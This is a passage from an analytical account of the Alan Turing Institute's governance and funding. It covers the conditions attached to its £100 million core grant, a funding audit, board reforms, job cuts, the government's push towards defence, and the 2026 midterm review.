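Critics of the Turing have often said that it lacked a national focus, but they have meant different things. The panel meant that it did not serve the whole British research community, whereas Chalmers was referring mainly to the priorities of the British state, especially defence.

Chalmers made this argument most directly in UnHerd in August 2025, after the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Turing telling it to concentrate on defence and national security. Chalmers saw a case for a well-funded defence technology institute, outside the government's slow bureaucracy, to work on drones, electronic warfare and sensors. He complained that ministers could not choose the Turing's chief executive or chair and had no part in setting its strategy. He said a 2017 law also prevented them from interfering in funding decisions once they had approved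 UKRI's overall strategy.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had reached a similar conclusion in July. It wanted the government to have the Turing "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). It argued that the institute needed new leadership and governance to play a credible part in meeting the country's AI, data and national security needs. Like Blair and Hague, it doubted that adjusting the existing institute would be enough, but it proposed rebuilding the Turing rather than creating the new laboratory they had wanted.

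The panel proposed a board that represented more of the field, with no member holding a veto, and wanted to make it easier for universities everywhere to take part. These changes would do little to make the Turing put defence first, because a board drawn from the whole research community would have many other priorities. Chalmers expected universities to resist closing academic programmes to make room for security work. More university partners could also bring in more part-time academics, which was his original complaint.

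An institute built around state priorities would instead need a narrow mission, mostly full-time staff and a clear line of responsibility to ministers. That would conflict with the panel's second requirement, independence. Crowcroft already thought "noisy side channels from government" were undermining the independence of research. In September 2025, Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reported fears that the turn towards defence would damage Britain's wider ambitions in AI.

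The panel and Chalmers both admired the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The panel valued it for bringing together people from across government and research, while Chalmers valued its separate team and its distance from academia. He suggested that it might survive as a sister organisation to the government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

The two aims can be partly reconciled. Defence was already one of the three Grand Challenges that the panel supported, and the panel's fourth requirement allowed the government to commission work from the Turing as long as the arrangement was clear to everyone. Ministers could pay for a dedicated defence programme while an independent board ran the rest. Removing the vetoes would help with either aim by letting the institute make decisions faster, but it would not settle which work should come first when money was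 short. UKRI later gave more weight to the state's priorities. According to Digital Watch's *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform*, UKRI's next review of the Turing also assessed how well the institute's work matched those priorities.

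## The conditions attached to the £100 million, and what became of them

The review panel recommended five more years of core funding for the Turing, provided that the institute met four conditions. It also made seven recommendations and three suggestions, ranging from a staffing plan to better publicity for the Turing's handbook on good research practice, but it tied the funding only to the conditions.

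### What the panel asked for

Under the governance condition, the trustees and EPSRC had until December 2024 to agree a revised constitution that would end the founding universities' control, including their vetoes, and a written plan setting out the changes. According to EPSRC's report, the panel preferred the constitution to be in place before EPSRC awarded any more core funding.

The Turing had to meet the conditions on strategy, implementation and finance by March 2024, about three months after the panel finished its report. For strategy, it had to state the results it expected from Turing 2.0, give more detail about each Grand Challenge and explain how its existing research would fit in. The panel supported the strategy, but thought people at the institute had explained it better in interviews than in the published document. It was less confident that the staff understood the plan as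 clearly as the chief executive and chair did.

The implementation plan had to include objectives, milestones, measures of success and a list of activities that would stop, change or begin. The Turing had not told the panel what outputs it expected or which older work would end.

The financial plan had to cover five years of income and spending, including expected leverage (money from other sources that core funding helps to attract). The panel had received no projections for those years. It had also struggled to work out from the Turing's documents how the institute had used its core funding, and so what the public had gained from it. EPSRC was to monitor the new plan and tell the Turing of any limits on how it could spend the core grant. The same condition required the institute to deal with every recommendation from UKRI's funding audit.

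### The funding audit

UKRI's funding auditors checked whether the Turing had charged costs properly to its research grants. For three reasons, they gave it "limited assurance", a weaker opinion than the governance auditors' "moderate assurance".

The first was inconsistent timesheets. When staff divide their time between projects, UKRI needs a record of their hours to know how much of their pay each grant should cover. The Turing could not show that the staff costs it had charged matched the hours worked, so the auditors could not rely on its figures for anyone not working solely on one UKRI project.

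The Turing also had no method for calculating overheads, such as each project's share of building and administrative costs, so it charged a flat rate instead. Finally, it used cash accounting for core spending, recording costs when it paid them. Large organisations usually use accruals accounting, which records costs when they arise. Cash accounting can put the cost of one year's work into the next year's figures, which makes it harder to see what a year's grant has paid for.

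These were weaknesses in record-keeping, and the auditors did not report any misuse of money. The Turing's annual accounts for 2022–23 had passed their external audit without qualification. EPSRC was partly responsible for two of the three problems, because it had agreed to the flat rate as an interim measure and had issued the guidance that led the Turing to use cash accounting. Even so, UKRI decided to examine the institute's final spending statement for each grant more closely before making the last payment, and to keep doing so until the Turing could show that it had fixed the problems.

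In September 2025 the Turing repaid EPSRC £0.8 million of its "ecosystem leadership" grant, according to the institute's annual report for 2024–25. The trustees gave no reason for the repayment and did not link it to the audit.

### From one-year grants to £100 million

The panel blamed some of the lack of planning on EPSRC's one-year grants, which made it a significant risk for the Turing to start a programme lasting several years. The money could also come late. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) records that EPSRC awarded £10 million for that year's running costs in August 2023, more than four months into the financial year. The institute could still have drawn up projections for different levels of funding, but it could not have known which to plan for.

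The panel asked EPSRC to commit for at least five years and to provide no less than £15 million a year, the existing level. That would have come to £75 million. The government's £100 million was a third more, an average of £20 million a year. EPSRC arranged for the payments to rise gradually:

| Financial year | Core grant | Above the panel's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £18 million | £3 million |
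| 2025–26 | £19 million | £4 million |
| 2026–27 | £20 million | £5 million |
| 2027–28 | £21 million | £6 million |
| 2028–29 | £22 million | £7 million |
| Total | £100 million | £25 million |

The award was more generous than the panel's minimum, but it did not restore the Turing's earlier income from EPSRC. That income fell from £28.7 million in 2022–23 to £20.3 million in 2024–25, the first year of the new award. Within it, funding for specific research programmes fell from £11.9 million to £2.4 million, two large programmes having ended between those years. The main benefit of the £100 million was that the Turing knew how much it would get until March 2029 and had more freedom in how to spend it.

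### How binding the conditions were

The Chancellor announced the £100 million in the March 2024 Budget, several weeks before the public could read the review. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* did not mention any conditions. EPSRC and the Turing already knew about them because the panel had finished its report in December. Times Higher Education reported the review's publication on 24 April, and EPSRC formally made the grant in May.

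The wording gave EPSRC considerable discretion. The panel defined a condition as something that the Turing and EPSRC had to resolve, "or have a clear timeline for resolution", before EPSRC released more core funding. The heading of the list of conditions said "and" instead of "or", which would be stricter. The looser version, under which a clear timeline was enough, is probably the right one, because the panel set the governance deadline nine months after the other three and said only that it would prefer the governance change to come before the funding. The panel also only advised EPSRC, which made the decision.

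The Turing and EPSRC both responded to the review in March 2024. Jean Innes, the Turing's chief executive, wrote that the institute was already addressing the conditions. She called governance the most crucial one and said the Turing had "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitution in line with EPSRC's and the panel's requirements. Kedar Pandya, responding for EPSRC, wrote that a "plan of action" was in place, with some changes made and others under way. Neither Innes nor Pandya went through the conditions one by one. When UKRI published the review in April, Pandya said EPSRC was "working with the Turing" to carry out the recommendations, according to UKRI.

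There is no clear public evidence that EPSRC signed off each condition. The grant in May implies that EPSRC was satisfied with either the Turing's work or its timetable, but it is unclear which. Outsiders can readily check only one of the four requirements, the constitution.

### What changed on the board

The founders approved the new constitution on 8 February 2024, ten months before the deadline. Each founder kept the right to a seat on the board, but could now only propose a shortlist of candidates, from which the board chose. There had to be at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees. The chair had to be independent and could break tied votes. The trustees could now choose the chair by a large majority, whereas previously the founders had to agree unanimously. In June 2024 the board also handed day-to-day decisions to the chief executive, which dealt with the panel's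 complaint that trustees were too involved in running the institute.

EPSRC gave up some of its formal power. Its trustee, Neil Viner, retired in August 2023, and by 2024–25 Pandya attended as an adviser, not a trustee.

These were real changes, but the board was slow to meet its new rule. At the end of 2024, when the panel's deadline passed, the universities' nominees still outnumbered the independents by five to four. The Alan Turing Institute says independents reached parity only in June 2025, when Sally Radwan joined. The five founding universities also kept their guaranteed seats, but the dozens of other universities in the Turing's network had none. The panel had wanted a board that represented the whole field, and the new constitution only partly achieved that.

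The reform also weakened outside advice. The institute already lacked a scientific advisory board, and after the constitution changed it stood down its Research and Innovation Advisory Committee too. In March 2024 its own board was still reviewing what should replace the two bodies. A year later the only advisory group in the annual report was one for the Turing's strategic partners. UKRI's governance auditors had said in 2023 that the institute needed to work out how to get external strategic advice.

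### Closures, job cuts and a protest by staff

In 2024–25 the Turing reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Managers had earlier planned to close or transfer about a quarter of 101 projects. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 78 include projects that had finished, and the institute did not publish a breakdown. Innes wrote that the cuts reflected the need to concentrate on fewer projects and were not a judgement on the quality of the work. She said this focus was in line with EPSRC's conditions.

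The timing suggests that the Turing did not fully meet the implementation condition by March 2024. The panel had asked for a list of the activities that would stop, but the institute decided which activities to stop in the financial year that began in April. It may have given EPSRC an outline earlier and filled in the details later, which the "clear timeline" wording would have allowed.

A review of operational staff followed. The Turing had given some employees notice of compulsory redundancy by the end of March 2025, and the restructuring was still going on in December 2025. In December 2024 staff had written to the trustees that they lacked confidence in the institute's leaders. The letter shows how badly relations had suffered, but not whether the closures were right. The panel had seen the risk a year earlier, when it recommended a clear plan for staffing and careers and said that every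 employee should understand their role under Turing 2.0.

In September 2025 the minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that UKRI had not investigated an anonymous whistleblowing complaint about the Turing (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). UKRI had passed the complaint to the institute, which was responsible for dealing with it as an independent organisation. UKRI later received the response to an independent review of the complaint. This was consistent with the Turing's status as a charity, but it meant that the main public funder relied on the institute to handle complaints about itself.

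The restructuring was also expensive, and the Turing ran deficits of £8.8 million in 2023–24 and £9.2 million in 2024–25. The trustees explained that it had been starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones, and had paid for both partly with money received in earlier years. They forecast a return to surplus and expected the institute to focus entirely on Turing 2.0 from 2026–27, three years after it published the strategy.

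By then the plan had shrunk. The strategy had promised at least three missions for each Grand Challenge, but the annual report for 2024–25 describes one for defence, two for the environment and one for health, with another in fundamental research. Some of the work was impressive. Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that the Turing helped Cambridge researchers develop, replaced the whole forecasting process with one AI model and could run on a desktop computer. In a six-week project for the government, Turing researchers built a small language model that ran on a laptop and matched the best large models of the time on a particular set of health questions.

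### The government asks for a defence institute

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's board proposing that it shift its focus to defence, national security and "sovereign capability", meaning technology for which the UK does not depend on other countries. He made further funding conditional on the change. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance later told Parliament that the Turing had made progress with its reforms but still needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects.

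Kyle wanted one theme to dominate, which went well beyond the 2023 conditions. The panel had approved a strategy with three themes and asked the Turing to explain it better. The institute tried to satisfy both Kyle and the panel. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* reports that the institute's leaders promised to continue work on the environment and health where this supported the government's aims and "the interests of our philanthropic and private funders".

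They had a practical reason for this answer, as several of the Turing's main partners, including the Met Office, the Gates Foundation and the drug company Roche, did not work mainly in defence. One employee told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute. Kyle's department replied that the Turing depended heavily on public funding, so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input". That is reasonable for future grants, but the Turing had won its £100 million with a plan for three Grand Challenges, and UKRI had praised all three when it announced the award.

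Innes resigned in August 2025, and the chair credited her with securing the core funding and overseeing the new approach to research.

### The 2026 midterm review

EPSRC normally expects institutes with core funding to hold a review halfway through the award. UKRI published the Turing's review in early April 2026, when £63 million of the £100 million was still to come. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* said that the institute had strong foundations and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) applied the verdict to the whole institute, which was harsher than UKRI's wording. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* linked the finding to the earlier panel's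 warning that the Turing had to reform to keep its funding.

The new reviewers made five main recommendations, and most of them returned to subjects that the 2023 conditions were supposed to have settled.

| Subject | Condition set in 2023 | What the Turing did | Recommendation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A constitution free of the founders' control | Changed its constitution in February 2024; independents reached parity in June 2025 | Stronger and more transparent governance, with key stakeholders represented on the board |
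| Strategy | A clear account of Turing 2.0 and its expected results | Kept three Grand Challenges and promised more defence work | A single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core |
| Implementation | Milestones, measures of success and a list of work to stop | Decided in 2024–25 to close, spin out or complete 78 projects | A stronger and more transparent way of setting priorities |
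| Finance | A five-year plan that EPSRC could monitor | Forecast a surplus after two years of deficits | A value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC |
| Scientific advice | None | Stood down two advisory bodies | External scientific advice and scrutiny reinstated |

The Turing's strategy drew criticism partly because the government had changed what it wanted. An institute that had followed the panel's advice perfectly would still have had three themes in 2026, rather than a single mission centred on defence. The finding on value for money is harder to excuse. The 2023 panel had asked for a financial plan with measures of performance, yet more than two years later the Turing and EPSRC still needed to agree how to assess value for money, and EPSRC shares the blame because the agreement required both of them.

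On governance, the new constitution had removed the obstacle that most worried the 2023 panel, but the board still had to choose between projects and explain its choices. The recommendation on scientific advice reversed a decision the Turing made during its own reforms.

UKRI gave the Turing until September 2026 to produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors" with UKRI's support, and said both would then be independently assessed. It did not announce that it would withhold payments if the plan was poor, but Charlotte Deane, who is responsible for AI at UKRI, said UKRI was prepared "to make difficult changes" to its investments.

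By October the Turing had a new chief executive, George Williamson. He argued that the UK needed its own AI so that it would not depend on foreign systems that other countries could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). Kyle had made a similar case for sovereign capability the year before.

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. The timing fits the independent assessment UKRI had promised, but it does not prove that the Turing delivered its plan by the September deadline or that the assessors approved it. "Positive progress" is also a lower standard than satisfactory value for money, which the Turing had failed to show in April.
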